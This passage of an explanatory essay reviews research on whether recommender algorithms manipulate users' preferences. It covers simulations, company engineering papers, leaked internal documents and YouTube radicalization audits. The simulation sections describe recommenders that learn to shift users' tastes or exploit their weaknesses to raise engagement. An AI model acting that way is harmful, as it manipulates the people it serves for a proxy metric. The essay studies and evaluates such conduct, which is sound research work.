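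Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a simple form of Q-learning because mathematicians have proved that it converges on the best available policy. It is therefore a good test of whether manipulation is the best policy in their small simulation. It is less informative about the larger neural networks that companies would use, which might settle on a different policy. Kasirzadeh and Evans list testing those networks as future work.

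### Predictability as a magnet

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Russell, Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan and Dylan Hadfield-Menell simulate users whose tastes are represented as directions on a circle. All users start near 130°. Users whose tastes are around 80° or 270° choose less randomly, so they engage more with a well-chosen feed. The effect is stronger around 270°.

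The simulated users expect future feeds to look like the present one, and they tend to adopt tastes that such feeds would satisfy, though they give much more weight to the tastes they already have. The simulation therefore assumes step 5 of Russell's argument, that some people are more predictable than others, and tests how a recommender responds.

A long-horizon system moved users' tastes away from where they started and concentrated them in the more predictable region. A myopic system pushed them the same way, but less strongly. The researchers then scored the items users chose by the users' tastes at the time, by their initial tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed with a random feed. They also trained a long-horizon system to raise all three scores at once, which in effect penalizes it for changing users' tastes.

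| How the chosen items score | Myopic | Long-horizon | Long-horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| By current tastes (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By tastes after a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

Looking ahead raised engagement by 31%, but judged by their original preferences, users would have got nothing out of what they were now choosing. The penalized system has by far the best sum, unsurprisingly, since it was trained to maximize that sum. The 30% fall in engagement, to below the level of the myopic system, is more informative, because a company would have to value the benefit quite highly to accept it.

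Companies cannot observe their users' tastes directly, so the researchers also tried to infer them from behavior. They trained a model on records of what simulated users saw and chose, then used it to forecast how tastes would evolve under a recommender that did not appear in the records. The forecasts were close to the truth. The model overestimated the sum for the unpenalized long-horizon system, at 8.91 instead of 6.33, but still ranked that system below the penalized one. A platform could in principle run such a check before launching a new algorithm, but it would need to know fairly well how users' tastes lead to their choices. The researchers assumed that they knew this.

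They chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive, and they acknowledge that real settings may not be like that. They also write that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence occurs in practice.

### Different people, different results

Other models start from different assumptions about people and reach very different conclusions. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, suppose that people move toward things they like and away from things they dislike. They represent a user's taste p and an item q as arrows of length one. The user's affinity for the item is p·q, which runs from −1 for loathing to 1 for a perfect match. After each showing, the new taste points in the direction of

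p + η(p·q)q

where η sets how impressionable the user is.

If η is 0.1, a user who starts with an affinity of only 0.1 for an item will have an affinity of 0.74 after 25 showings and over 0.99 after 50. A recommender can therefore pick almost anything the user doesn't dislike and repeat it until the user loves it. Dean and Morgenstern show that this makes maximizing ratings nearly trivial. A system gains very little by planning ahead, yet users change a great deal. If a feed keeps giving each person the available item closest to their taste, each person's taste collapses onto that item, and people who began with slightly different tastes end up with the same one. This collapse differs from polarization because it happens within each small neighborhood of taste.

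In another kind of model, users are harmed even though their preferences never change. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give each simulated user five preferences and five weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to cliffhangers. Every day a recommender chooses one of 1,000 videos, and the user is more likely to finish a video that fits both their preferences and their weaknesses. The user benefits only from the fit with their preferences.

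Gorman and Armstrong modeled a recommender that knew everything about its users. When it picked the video users were likeliest to finish, they finished it 77% of the time, compared with 46% when it picked the video they would most enjoy. On a scale where zero is the value of doing something else with the time, the first approach was worth about −2.4 to the user and the second about +3. Gorman and Armstrong chose the zero point, so the negative value depends on their guess about what else people might be doing. The first system only picked the video likeliest to be finished each day, so this is a proxy failure that involves no attitude change, long-term planning or anything Russell would call altering the user's mind.

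The preprint *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (Araújo, August 2026) shows most clearly how much the results depend on the simulated users. It simulates people with opinions between −1 and 1 who influence one another both in person and through a feed. The feed doesn't learn but follows a fixed rule, which may favor similar opinions, favor opinions different enough to provoke, or ignore opinions.

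If people only move toward views fairly close to their own, the neutral feed brings scattered groups together and the similarity feed preserves echo chambers, as is usually expected. Araújo then adds repulsion, so that people move away from any opinion at least 0.9 from theirs, and this reverses the ranking of the two feeds. By the end of the run, the neutral feed has pushed practically everyone to one extreme or the other, with an average distance from the center of 1.00. The average is 0.95 for the provocative feed. It is only 0.79 for the similarity feed, because that feed rarely shows people the views that repel them.

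The same neutral feed thus reduces or increases polarization, depending on whether people are assumed to recoil from opposing views. The evidence for that assumption is mixed. Araújo cites a field experiment in which Republicans who saw liberal posts for a month became more conservative, but also other interventions that reduced polarization or left it unchanged, and laboratory experiments that found little sign of repulsion. Kasirzadeh and Evans based their partisans on that field experiment. If people do not generally recoil from opposing views, the tactic their system learned would not work on them, though it might find another.

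### Which changes are unwanted?

To penalize a recommender for changing people, a designer must decide which changes are bad. The simplest rule is to count every departure from a user's initial tastes as bad. Dean and Morgenstern adopt a version of this rule as a design goal, and find that showing only the item closest to a user's taste fails to meet it, because the user drifts toward that item. A better policy chooses at random among items on different sides of the user's taste, so that their effects roughly cancel. For example, a listener halfway between folk and jazz would get some of each. This policy is guaranteed to meet the goal only if the catalog is varied enough and people become less impressionable over time.

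Krueger and colleagues distinguish a system with no incentive to change preferences from one with an incentive to preserve them, and they often prefer the first. People have good reasons to change their minds, and a system rewarded for keeping opinions fixed would be penalized for showing someone a persuasive argument.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* therefore tries to allow for "natural" change. Ideally, this would mean how a person's tastes would develop if they could see and take in all the available content. Nobody can observe that, so the study instead uses how tastes develop under a random feed, which is at least not designed to steer them. It treats any large deviation from this path as suspect. The researchers describe the approach as deliberately cautious and accept that it will penalize some harmless recommenders.

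Random feeds also affect users, however. In the simulation, users with a random feed also drifted toward a predictable region of the circle, but it was the other region, around 80°. A random feed is also the wrong comparison for many welcome changes. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, mention that one of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes otherwise, so as not to miss out on the cooking. Suppose a video feed changed this taste with a month of good recipes. A random feed would be very unlikely to do this, so the recommender would be penalized for a change the user wanted.

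Ashton and Franklin conclude that a system has to learn people's meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about their own preferences. Someone with a guilty pleasure, for example, likes something but wishes they didn't. Two people can undergo the same change in taste, and one may welcome it while the other resents it, so measuring the change alone can't distinguish the two cases. People also care how a change comes about. They generally approve of learning something for themselves but object when somebody else engineers the result. One proposal is for the feed to predict how a recommendation would change a user and ask permission first, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a system might get around this by changing the user's meta-preferences and then obtaining consent honestly.

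Kasirzadeh and Evans define user tampering without judging which preference changes are good or bad. They say a system exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. This definition classifies the worked example correctly. With a first click rate of 0.20, a long-horizon system shows the extreme item only because users' preferences can change, so it is tampering. At 0.35, it would show the extreme item even if preferences couldn't change, so it is not tampering, although just as many users convert.

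The definition identifies a strategy but does not establish whether that strategy causes harm. Applying the definition directly to a real platform would also require training the system a second time, on people its recommendations could not affect.

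## What engineering papers and company documents show about real systems

A real recommender would need a long horizon, exploration (showing some items that do not look best, to learn how people respond) and feedback that connects the items it shows to how the user later changes in order to learn the kind of manipulation that Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated. Several companies have published enough detail about their systems to check for these features.

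### Notifications at Facebook

*Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018), which came up in the 2021 dispute over evidence, describes a system that decided whether Facebook should send a person each possible phone notification. An earlier system had used a weighted sum of predictions, much as a feed does. The new one estimated the long-run reward from sending the notification and from dropping it, and sent it if sending was better by a large enough margin. The reward rose when the person was active on Facebook and fell a little with every notification. A version for people who manage Facebook pages learned from records spanning several weeks. Engineers retrained the main version every day on the results of its own decisions, some of which were exploratory.

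The conditions for learned manipulation were therefore in place at Facebook by 2018, but the system had very little power. It could only send or withhold alerts, and engineers tuned its threshold so that it sent about as many as the previous system. Well-timed alerts may teach someone to open the app more often, but they are a poor way to change that person's politics.

Horizon also includes a tool that checks whether a problem suits reinforcement learning. The tool looks for a feature of the situation that depends on the system's actions and also predicts its reward. If there is none, a simpler method will work as well. This test is very close to the condition under which *Agent Incentives* finds an instrumental control incentive. Engineers thus have a reason to use reinforcement learning only where a system can gain by influencing something, although that may be something harmless, such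 as the number of alerts a person has already received that day.

### Looking ahead at YouTube

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes the use of REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, in one of the many candidate generators that nominate videos for YouTube's home page and side panel. The reward for a nomination depended on what the user did over the next four to ten hours. That is long enough to reward a video that starts an evening of viewing, but a short time in which to change someone's political views.

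To explore, the software chose recommendations for 5% of users partly at random from the most likely candidates. Learning from these users' responses raised viewing time by 0.07%. Training the model to find a good set of videos, instead of concentrating on the single best one, raised it by 0.85%. The old and new versions in each test were trained with the same reward, so neither figure measures the effect of looking ahead.

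The New York Times' *The Making of a YouTube Radical* (2019) gave this system a much worse reputation. It reported that the previous algorithm had kept recommending more of the same until users got bored, and that Google's researchers hoped to keep them watching longer by steering them to other parts of YouTube. It also quoted Minmin Chen, the paper's lead author, as saying in a conference talk, "We can really lead the users toward a different state." A YouTube spokesman replied that reinforcement learning was meant to correct a bias toward popular content.

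The quotation may sound worse than it is, because in reinforcement learning a "state" is whatever the system records about its situation. Here it is a set of numbers summarizing what the user has watched, so getting a fan of cooking videos to watch one about sailing would count as leading them to a different state. The paper also supports the spokesman, since one of the changes tested in it nearly tripled the share of nominations from outside the most-nominated videos. Still, if The New York Times is right, staff wanted to broaden people's tastes to keep them watching. That would be a mild version of what Russell describes, though the idea came from the researchers, not the algorithm. The researchers' tests measured viewing, so they do not show whether anyone's tastes changed.

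Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, ran a cleaner test of optimizing for long-term engagement, using a method called SlateQ. YouTube's existing home page ranker scored videos partly by predicted immediate engagement. The researchers replaced that term with an estimate of engagement over the following days and kept the same inputs and network design. Over three weeks, users with the new ranker had sessions with more engagement time. The test did not show why, but one possible reason is benign. In the researchers' simulation, systems that optimized for long-term engagement recommended higher-quality items than one that considered only immediate engagement, and this made sessions last longer.

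### Habits at Spotify and return visits at Kuaishou

Spotify looks much further ahead. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, describe a podcast recommender with a horizon of 60 days. It scores shows that a user has never tried as follows:

score = P(listen) × (1 + expected number of later days with the show)

Suppose a user has a 20% chance of trying a celebrity interview show and would return to it on two days. The same user has a 10% chance of trying a history series but would return to it on nine. The interviews score 0.6 and the history series scores 1.0. A myopic system would recommend the interviews, because the user is more likely to try them.

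In a test with one recommendation per person, fewer people tried the show that the long-horizon system recommended. But among users for whom the choice of system could make a difference, the long-horizon system increased total listening to the recommended show by 81% over 60 days. Spotify now uses the approach for hundreds of millions of listeners.

This is the clearest published case of a recommender that is rewarded for lasting changes in what its users do. Maystre and colleagues designed it on the hypothesis that recommendations work by helping people form habits. But a new habit need not be a new preference, because people may have found something they would always have enjoyed, as Freitas-Groff argued about YouTube channels. The reward also counts only later listening to the same show, so a podcast that drew people into a political movement would get no credit for the other shows they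 took up.

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, comes closest to meeting all the conditions in a feed. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes a system trained to shorten the time between a user leaving the app and reopening it. The system counts all future absences but gives each one 5% less weight than the one before, so an absence 14 visits ahead matters about half as much as the next one. Its training also rewards watch time and interactions. It explores by varying its choices at random, with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations.

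Kuaishou's system sets the eight weights in the ranking formula at each request, rather than choosing videos itself. It might learn that a certain user returns sooner when predicted comments count for more, which could put more arguments in that user's feed. But it has no direct way to pick videos that would convert someone to a cause. The live test compared the system with another automated method of setting weights, so the results do not isolate the value of a long horizon. In a simulator, counting later absences as well as the next one shortened the average absence by only 2%, from 2.00 days to 1.96.

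| System | What it was trained to raise | Horizon | Share of users in the test | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook notifications | Activity and interactions, minus a cost per notification | Long-term; weeks of records for page managers | Not stated | "Significant", no figure |
| YouTube REINFORCE | Clicks, watch time and other activity | 4–10 hours | 5% for exploration | Viewing time +0.07% and +0.85% |
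| YouTube SlateQ | Engagement | Days, number not stated | "Small" | Positive, shown only in a graph |
| Spotify podcasts | Days spent with the recommended show | 60 days | Tens of millions of users across tests | Podcast listening +1.7% in week 8 of a larger test |
| Kuaishou | Quicker returns, watch time and interactions | All later visits, with declining weight | Not stated | App opens +0.45%, daily users +0.2% |

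### Published code and generative recommenders

X's published ranking code uses a simpler design. The notes to the first release, in 2023, gave a like a weight of 0.5, a reply 13.5, a reply that the post's author then engaged with 75, and a report −369. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) describes a new release in January 2026, built around a model adapted from the chatbot Grok. X still ranks posts by a weighted sum of predicted responses. The sum has no term for the user's later behavior, so the formula as published is myopic.

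Code shows the form of a ranking rule but includes no experiment on how the rule affects people. Leibniz-HBI, a German media research institute, doubts that the release even settles how X ranks posts. Its *Code of X's Algorithm Published* notes that only part of the code is public and that Grok's role in choosing posts is unclear. In May 2026, X added software that runs the whole process.

Other companies have turned to generative recommenders, which produce the identifiers of recommended items much as a chatbot produces text. Kuaishou's *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a one-week test on 5% of traffic, in which the generative model alone hardly changed the time people spent in the app. When a second model chose among the generative model's suggestions by scoring their expected reward, time spent rose by 0.54% in the main app and 1.24% in a lighter version.

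The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) calls time in the app "the most important metric" and reports gains of 0.467% and 0.741%. It also reports that learning from a reward model tended to increase likes and other interactions, while using users' actual feedback as the reward tended to increase time spent.

*Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) describes a part of Kwai Brazil's service where generative models supplied 57% of what people saw by July 2026. In a seven-day test on 7.32% of devices, adding separate components for goals such as watch time and sharing raised usage time by 0.37%. *PLUM* (2025) reports that Google has also tested a generative model in YouTube's production setup.

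Producing recommendations this way does not by itself make a system optimize further ahead. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) describes a system that does optimize for reward over a whole session. But the system learns only from records of earlier recommenders' choices, so it can't try out a tactic and see what happens.

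### Would anyone notice?

None of these documents shows a feed raising its score by making users' opinions more extreme or their choices easier to predict. This is limited reassurance, because the live tests measured outcomes such as viewing time and return visits. Those can rise either because a system changed people's tastes or because it got better at finding what they already liked. To distinguish the two, a company could ask people about their tastes before and after a test.

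The long-term effect of a recommendation would also be hard for an algorithm to learn. Maystre and colleagues compare estimating it to estimating what one unhealthy meal does to lifetime health. When they tried to distinguish two recommendation policies by all podcast listening over the following 60 days, 2.56 million records were not enough. Their own method, which measures only habitual listening to the recommended show, needed less than a hundred-thousandth as much data for the same precision. Similarly, Pinterest's engineers report in *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) that it is often unclear which content brought a user back. These difficulties count against the idea that a general-purpose learner would easily stumble on subtle ways to change people. Spotify's system succeeded because engineers designed it to look for a specific kind of change.

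Staff can also lengthen a system's effective horizon without meaning to. If they try many myopic rankers and keep those with the best retention after a month, they select for any effects on users that raise retention over that month, much as population-based training did in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues. A version that got users hooked on outrage might win. But a company can compare only a limited number of versions, and each differs from the others in several ways, so this process would select for manipulation slowly and noisily.

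### YouTube changes its target

The documents provide much better evidence of proxy failure. Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how likely users were to click on them, and clickbait thumbnails, including sexualized ones, became ubiquitous, according to Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. In March 2012, the company gave more weight to watch time. The New York Times reported that within weeks, total watch time was growing while views were falling.

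The new target favored people who made long videos, which unintentionally helped far-right commentators who already produced video essays and podcasts. Current and former employees told the newspaper anonymously that executives in those years rarely considered whether the algorithm was spreading extreme content. *What are you optimizing for?* describes such trade-offs as a general weakness of fixing problems one at a time, since moving from clicks to time spent may reduce clickbait but increase addiction.

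In January 2019 YouTube began to recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules or misinform people in harmful ways. Human raters judged sample videos, and software learned to recognize similar ones. That December the company said that Americans were spending 70% less time, on average, watching such videos through recommendations from channels they did not subscribe to. Outsiders could not check the figure, because YouTube decided which videos counted and held the data. Its officials also told The New York Times that, on average, the system recommended less extreme videos to people who had watched an extreme one, but they declined to share the evidence.

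The borderline policy follows a pattern that *What are you optimizing for?* finds across the industry, in which staff notice a problem, build a way to measure it and then adjust the ranking. Problems that affect the designers and their friends are more likely to be addressed this way, because staff have to notice a problem before they can measure it.

### Meaningful social interactions at Facebook

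In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favor "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family, and presented the change as good for people's well-being. Internal documents later showed that the company also had a business motive, which was to reverse a decline in commenting and sharing. Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied thousands of pages of these documents, and the Wall Street Journal began reporting on them in September 2021.

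According to the Journal, Facebook gave a post one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment. It then adjusted the points for the relationship between the people involved. Before that adjustment, a post with 100 likes would earn 100 points, while one with 10 likes, 10 angry reactions and 5 significant comments would earn 210, though far fewer people had responded to it.

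The Washington Post reported in October 2021 that Facebook's data scientists had found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. Political parties had also noticed the new incentives. In an internal report from April 2019, two researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated that the algorithm change had led it to go from 50% negative posts to 80%. This is one team's account of itself, and politicians have an interest in blaming the algorithm for their tone. If it is accurate, it is an example of the kind of harm that A/B tests miss.

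Facebook cut the weight of reactions in stages. In September 2020 it set the weight of the angry reaction to zero and made "love" and "sad" worth two likes each. The Post reported that users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook did not change. The old weight had therefore caused harm without increasing engagement.

Facebook staff met more resistance to another fix, which was to stop favoring posts that the software expected to set off long chains of resharing. Facebook made this change for civic and health content in 2020. According to an internal account of a meeting, Mark Zuckerberg did not want to extend it if it would materially reduce the proxy, meaningful social interactions. *What are you optimizing for?* reports that by 2021 Facebook had published no results on whether the 2018 change improved anyone's well-being.

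Employees rather than a learning algorithm chose these weights and decided which to correct, so the episode has little bearing on learned manipulation. It is strong evidence of proxy failure and some evidence of amplification. Haugen also chose which files to copy, and reporters chose which to quote. A memo may record only one employee's opinion, and a colleague's rebuttal may not have been copied.

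### Documents from the lawsuits over young users

Lawsuits accusing platforms of harming children have made more documents public, but these are also selective, because lawyers quote what helps their case. In October 2024 NPR reported on passages that faulty redaction had exposed in Kentucky's suit against TikTok. The passages described TikTok's tests of a tool that reminded teenagers of a daily time limit. One project manager had written, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." In the tests, average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to about 107.

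In November 2025 Reuters reported on a court filing by US school districts suing Meta (Facebook's parent company) and other platforms. The filing described a 2020 Meta study, Project Mercury, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta halted the project. The plaintiffs accused the company of burying evidence of harm, while Meta said the study's method was flawed. Even with a sound method, the study would have tested the effect of using Facebook at all, not the effect of how it ranks posts.

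The documents are more direct evidence of what companies were trying to increase. Reuters reported that at a Los Angeles trial in February 2026, a lawyer showed jurors emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Zuckerberg set out aims to raise time spent on the app by double-digit percentages. Zuckerberg testified that Meta had once set goals for time spent but had since changed its approach.

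## Audits and browsing records on radicalization

Tufekci's claim that YouTube leads viewers to ever more extreme videos is about amplification, and outsiders can test it without seeing the company's code. Several teams have tried since 2019. Some found signs of a pipeline to the far right, while others found that YouTube's recommendations steer people away from it. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in their methods.

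### Following the commenters

*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) looked for the pipeline in comment sections. The researchers sorted 281 channels into three communities. The "Intellectual Dark Web" consisted of academics and podcast hosts who discussed contentious subjects such as race and IQ. The alt-lite denied being white supremacist but flirted with such ideas, while the alt-right openly backed ideas such as a white ethnostate. The researchers added 68 ordinary media channels for comparison, collected 72 million comments, and tracked people who had at first commented only on the milder channels.

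Of the trackable people who commented only on Intellectual Dark Web or alt-lite videos in 2017, about 12% later commented on an alt-right video, compared with roughly 5% of those who started with the media channels. About 40% of alt-right commenters in 2018 had once commented only on the two milder communities, while no more than 6% had started with the media channels.

This is good evidence that people moved, but not that YouTube's software caused it. The hosts often appeared on one another's shows. Joe Rogan interviewed the YouTuber Carl Benjamin, who debated the white supremacist Richard Spencer, so a fan could get from one to the next by following the guests. Labeling whole channels can also overcount exposure to the alt-right. One alt-right channel began with videos about working out and video games, and a comment under one of those would count.

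Commenters are also an unusual minority of viewers. One critique cited a Jordan Peterson video with 4.7 million views and only ten thousand comments, and noted that people may comment on a video to provoke its fans. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had checked for this by reading 900 random comments and found only five that criticized the video.

The researchers tested the recommendations separately. Between May and July 2019 they collected more than two million of them and simulated viewers who each followed five in a row at random. Starting from an alt-lite channel, about one simulated viewer in 25 came across an alt-right channel through YouTube's lists of related channels. Through recommended videos, about one in 2,000 did. Even that is probably too high, because the simulation ignored the more than three quarters of recommendations that led outside the 349 channels. The researchers warned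 that their data were only a snapshot and did not reflect personalization.

### Accounts with no history

Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019), in *Algorithmic Extremism*, drew a much bolder conclusion from the same kind of data. They were also the critics who had objected to relying on commenters. They recorded the recommendations on videos from 816 political channels and estimated how often one channel's viewers saw another channel recommended:

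impressions from A to B = (share of A's recommendations that point to B) × (A's views) × 10

The 10 is the number of recommendations counted per video. If A gets a million views a day and a tenth of its recommendations point to B, then B gets a million impressions a day from A.

By this measure, YouTube favored mainstream outlets. It showed viewers of conspiracy channels far more recommendations for partisan right-wing channels, a group dominated by Fox News, than it showed in the other direction. White nationalist and conspiracy channels received almost no recommendations. Ledwich and Zaitsev concluded that the algorithm "actively discourages" viewers from visiting extremist content.

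However, Ledwich and Zaitsev collected the recommendations with an anonymous account that had never watched anything. They named this as their main limitation, but argued that YouTube was unlikely to apply vastly different criteria to logged-in users. McCann replied in *A critique of “Algorithmic Extremism”* that the whole point of such a system is to tailor recommendations to the individual. The YouTube engineering paper that Ledwich and Zaitsev cited in their defense lists watch history among the inputs. McCann reads their results as holding only for newcomers.

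That objection defeats the broad conclusion. The rabbit-hole claim is about viewers whose clicks shape their later recommendations, so an account with no clicks cannot test it. The narrower result is still useful because it shows that in late 2019 YouTube was not recommending white nationalist videos to users with no history.

### Bots with a script

A sock puppet audit can supply the missing history by having automated accounts follow a viewing script and record what the platform recommends. *Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content* describes an early audit of three platforms. It found that YouTube promoted extreme content to accounts that had watched far-right material, but it found no such amplification on Reddit or on Gab, a social network with lax moderation. A platform can evidently host a lot of extreme material without its recommender promoting it.

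The largest audit is by Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, in *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023). They trained 100,000 bots to represent five political positions, from very left to very right. Each bot watched 100 videos with the assigned slant, for 30 seconds each. To score a video's slant, the team looked at the people who had shared it on Twitter and counted the well-known left-wing accounts (L) and right-wing accounts (R) that they followed:

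slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

If the counts are 80 on the right and 20 on the left, the video scores 0.6, which is just enough to make it "very right". After training, each bot recorded its home page and then followed the "up next" recommendation 20 times in a row.

The home pages matched the bots' politics fairly closely. The first recommendation was a very-right video for 65.5% of very-right bots and a very-left video for 58.0% of very-left bots. Following the trail of recommendations had less effect. Very-right bots saw 37% more very-right videos by the end of the trail than at the start, but the average slant of those videos rose only from 0.77 to 0.79. Very-left bots saw no lasting increase in very-left videos.

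The team also checked the recommendations against lists of 4,150 channels that earlier researchers had put in categories such as "Conspiracy" and "Alt-right". Their share rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, and 36.1% of the bots encountered at least one. The last figure is high because each bot received about 80 recommendations along the trail, so even a rare kind of video will reach many bots. Adding up the study's counts gives about 90,000 such recommendations out of eight million, or 1.1%. The rate was 1.4% for very-right bots and 1.0% for centrist ones.

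The lists are also broad. They include the Intellectual Dark Web, religious conservatives and socialists, so Joe Rogan's podcast counts as problematic along with QAnon channels.

Iyer's *New study suggests rightwing bias in YouTube recommendation algorithm* quotes a critic who objected that the bots had no real viewing histories and that real users do not "blindly follow recommendations". Haroon and colleagues accept that their audit shows what would happen if people followed every recommendation. An early version of their paper, *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022), defends trained bots as a compromise between blank accounts and real people. Trained bots set off the feedback loop between viewing and recommendations, which blank accounts do not, and they have none of the personal preferences that could explain the result if real people were used.

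### What real viewers did

In a browsing panel, real people let researchers record the pages they visit. Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues studied records from more than 300,000 Americans between 2016 and 2019. The first version of their paper, *Evaluating the scale, growth, and origins of right-wing echo chambers on YouTube*, reported a "small but growing" far-right echo chamber. The later version described far-right viewers as a small and stable share of those who watched news on YouTube. On average, people did not watch more radical content as the months passed or as a session went on, and those who watched it on YouTube tended to read similar material elsewhere.

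Those records showed what people watched but not what YouTube recommended to them. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, recorded both. Between July and December 2020, 1,181 Americans used a browser extension that logged their visits and saved the recommendations on their screens. The researchers recruited extra people who had expressed resentment toward women or racial minorities, or who used YouTube heavily, and then weighted the sample to resemble the adult population.

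Only 6.1% of participants watched any video from an extremist channel, and 15.4% watched one from an "alternative" channel, a milder category made up roughly of anti-woke commentary. 0.6% of participants, or about seven people in this sample, accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist videos, so any detailed description of the audience for those videos is based on very few viewers.

The best predictor of watching alternative videos was hostile sexism, which a survey had measured in 2018. The statistical model predicts 0.4 minutes a week for a person with the lowest possible score and 383 minutes for a person with the highest, though the range of uncertainty for the higher figure runs from 76 to 1,933 minutes. Racial resentment predicted watching only when the researchers did not account for hostile sexism.

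Most of these viewers had already chosen this material. People who subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 85% of views of extremist videos, and subscribers to at least one alternative channel accounted for 93% of views of alternative videos. About half the views of each kind came from links outside YouTube, compared with 41–42% for other videos. Visits to fringe sites such as Gab and 4chan immediately preceded 9.3% of views of extremist videos.

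Chen and colleagues then defined a rabbit hole precisely and counted how often one occurred. Each row of the table adds a condition to the ones above it.

| Condition | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| It led to a more extreme type of channel than the one before | 0.07% | 5.4% |
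| The person did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The person did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Only 1.0% of participants met all four conditions with an extremist video, but YouTube has more than 250 million active users in the United States, and 1% of them would be 2.5 million people over about five months. The researchers call their figures a lower bound, partly because the extension did not record viewing on phones.

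### Bots with a real person's past

Neither kind of study measures what the recommender adds. A panel has no record of what the same person would have watched without recommendations, and a scripted bot has no preferences to compare them with. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024), combined the two methods. In early 2023 they ran the following experiment:

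1. They took a sequence of 120 videos that a real person had watched between October 2021 and December 2022.
2. Four logged-in bots each watched the first 60, so YouTube had the same information about all of them.
3. One bot, the control, went on to watch the person's other 60 videos.
4. The other three bots stopped copying the person and followed a rule. One always played the top video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one picked at random from the home page.
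5. The researchers scored every video for partisanship and subtracted each rule-following bot's score from the control's.

If the control's videos are more partisan, the person's own choices were more extreme than the recommendations, and if they are less partisan, the recommender was pushing toward more extreme videos. The team used 125 histories, 93 of them from people who watched a lot of far-right news. Such histories made up about 1% of the full sample, so a random draw would have missed nearly all of them.

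The recommendations were less partisan than the people, with an estimated starting gap of 0.029 for the top sidebar video, 0.016 for a random sidebar video and 0.047 for the home page. The gap widened by an estimated 0.002 to 0.003 with each far-right video in the first 60, so someone with 40 far-right videos in their history would have a gap of about 0.15 for the top sidebar video. For scale, the study plots average scores on an axis from −0.24 to 0.24. The gap was small for centrists, and the bots' viewing did not become more extreme over time. A further experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results.

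In a second experiment, bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist's. After roughly 30 more videos, the sidebar recommendations looked like those for a centrist. The change took no longer when the bots had first watched 120 videos from the far-right viewer's history. The home page changed more slowly, and a few far-right videos still appeared there after the bots had watched 90 centrist ones.

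These results fit poorly with Russell's account. If YouTube's software had learned to make partisans more extreme, following its recommendations should have led to more extreme videos than their own habits did. In 2023 it led to milder ones. However, the bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and a strategy that works by slowly changing a person would not work on a bot.

The control also reflects some of the recommender's influence, because real people find some of their videos through recommendations, and earlier recommendations may have helped form the habits that the bots copied. The experiment therefore compares someone who chooses among YouTube's recommendations and other sources with someone who watches whatever YouTube recommends first.

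### Why the bots and the people disagreed

Suppose far-right videos make up 60% of what one man watches, 20% of what YouTube recommends to him, and 1% of what it recommends to the average viewer. A sock puppet audit would show that YouTube recommends far more of these videos to him than to the average viewer (20% against 1%). A counterfactual bot would show that he would watch fewer of them if he simply followed the recommendations (20% against 60%). Both findings are correct, but the first matters more if he is trying to stop watching these videos, and the second matters more for explaining why he watches so many.

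Scripted bots also behave in ways that few people do, watching political videos of a single slant and accepting every recommendation. In the 2020 panel, people who did not subscribe to alternative or extremist channels rarely saw recommendations for them and rarely followed the ones they saw. But averages over a panel can hide what happens to its few most susceptible members. Despite their different headline results, both methods show that YouTube gave partisans more of what they already watched and seldom led anyone else to extreme content.

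Nearly all of this evidence about recommendations dates from after YouTube began limiting borderline videos in January 2019, so it cannot settle whether Tufekci was right in 2018, and nobody outside the company can rerun the old system to check. The comments and the first browsing panel cover earlier years, but they do not include the recommendations people saw. Chen and colleagues mention simulations from 2019 and later in which problematic videos became less common among recommendations, which would fit an earlier algorithm that recommended more of them. They also point out that some participants who subscribed to those channels in 2020 may have found them through recommendations years before.

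### Twitter, TikTok and the supply of content

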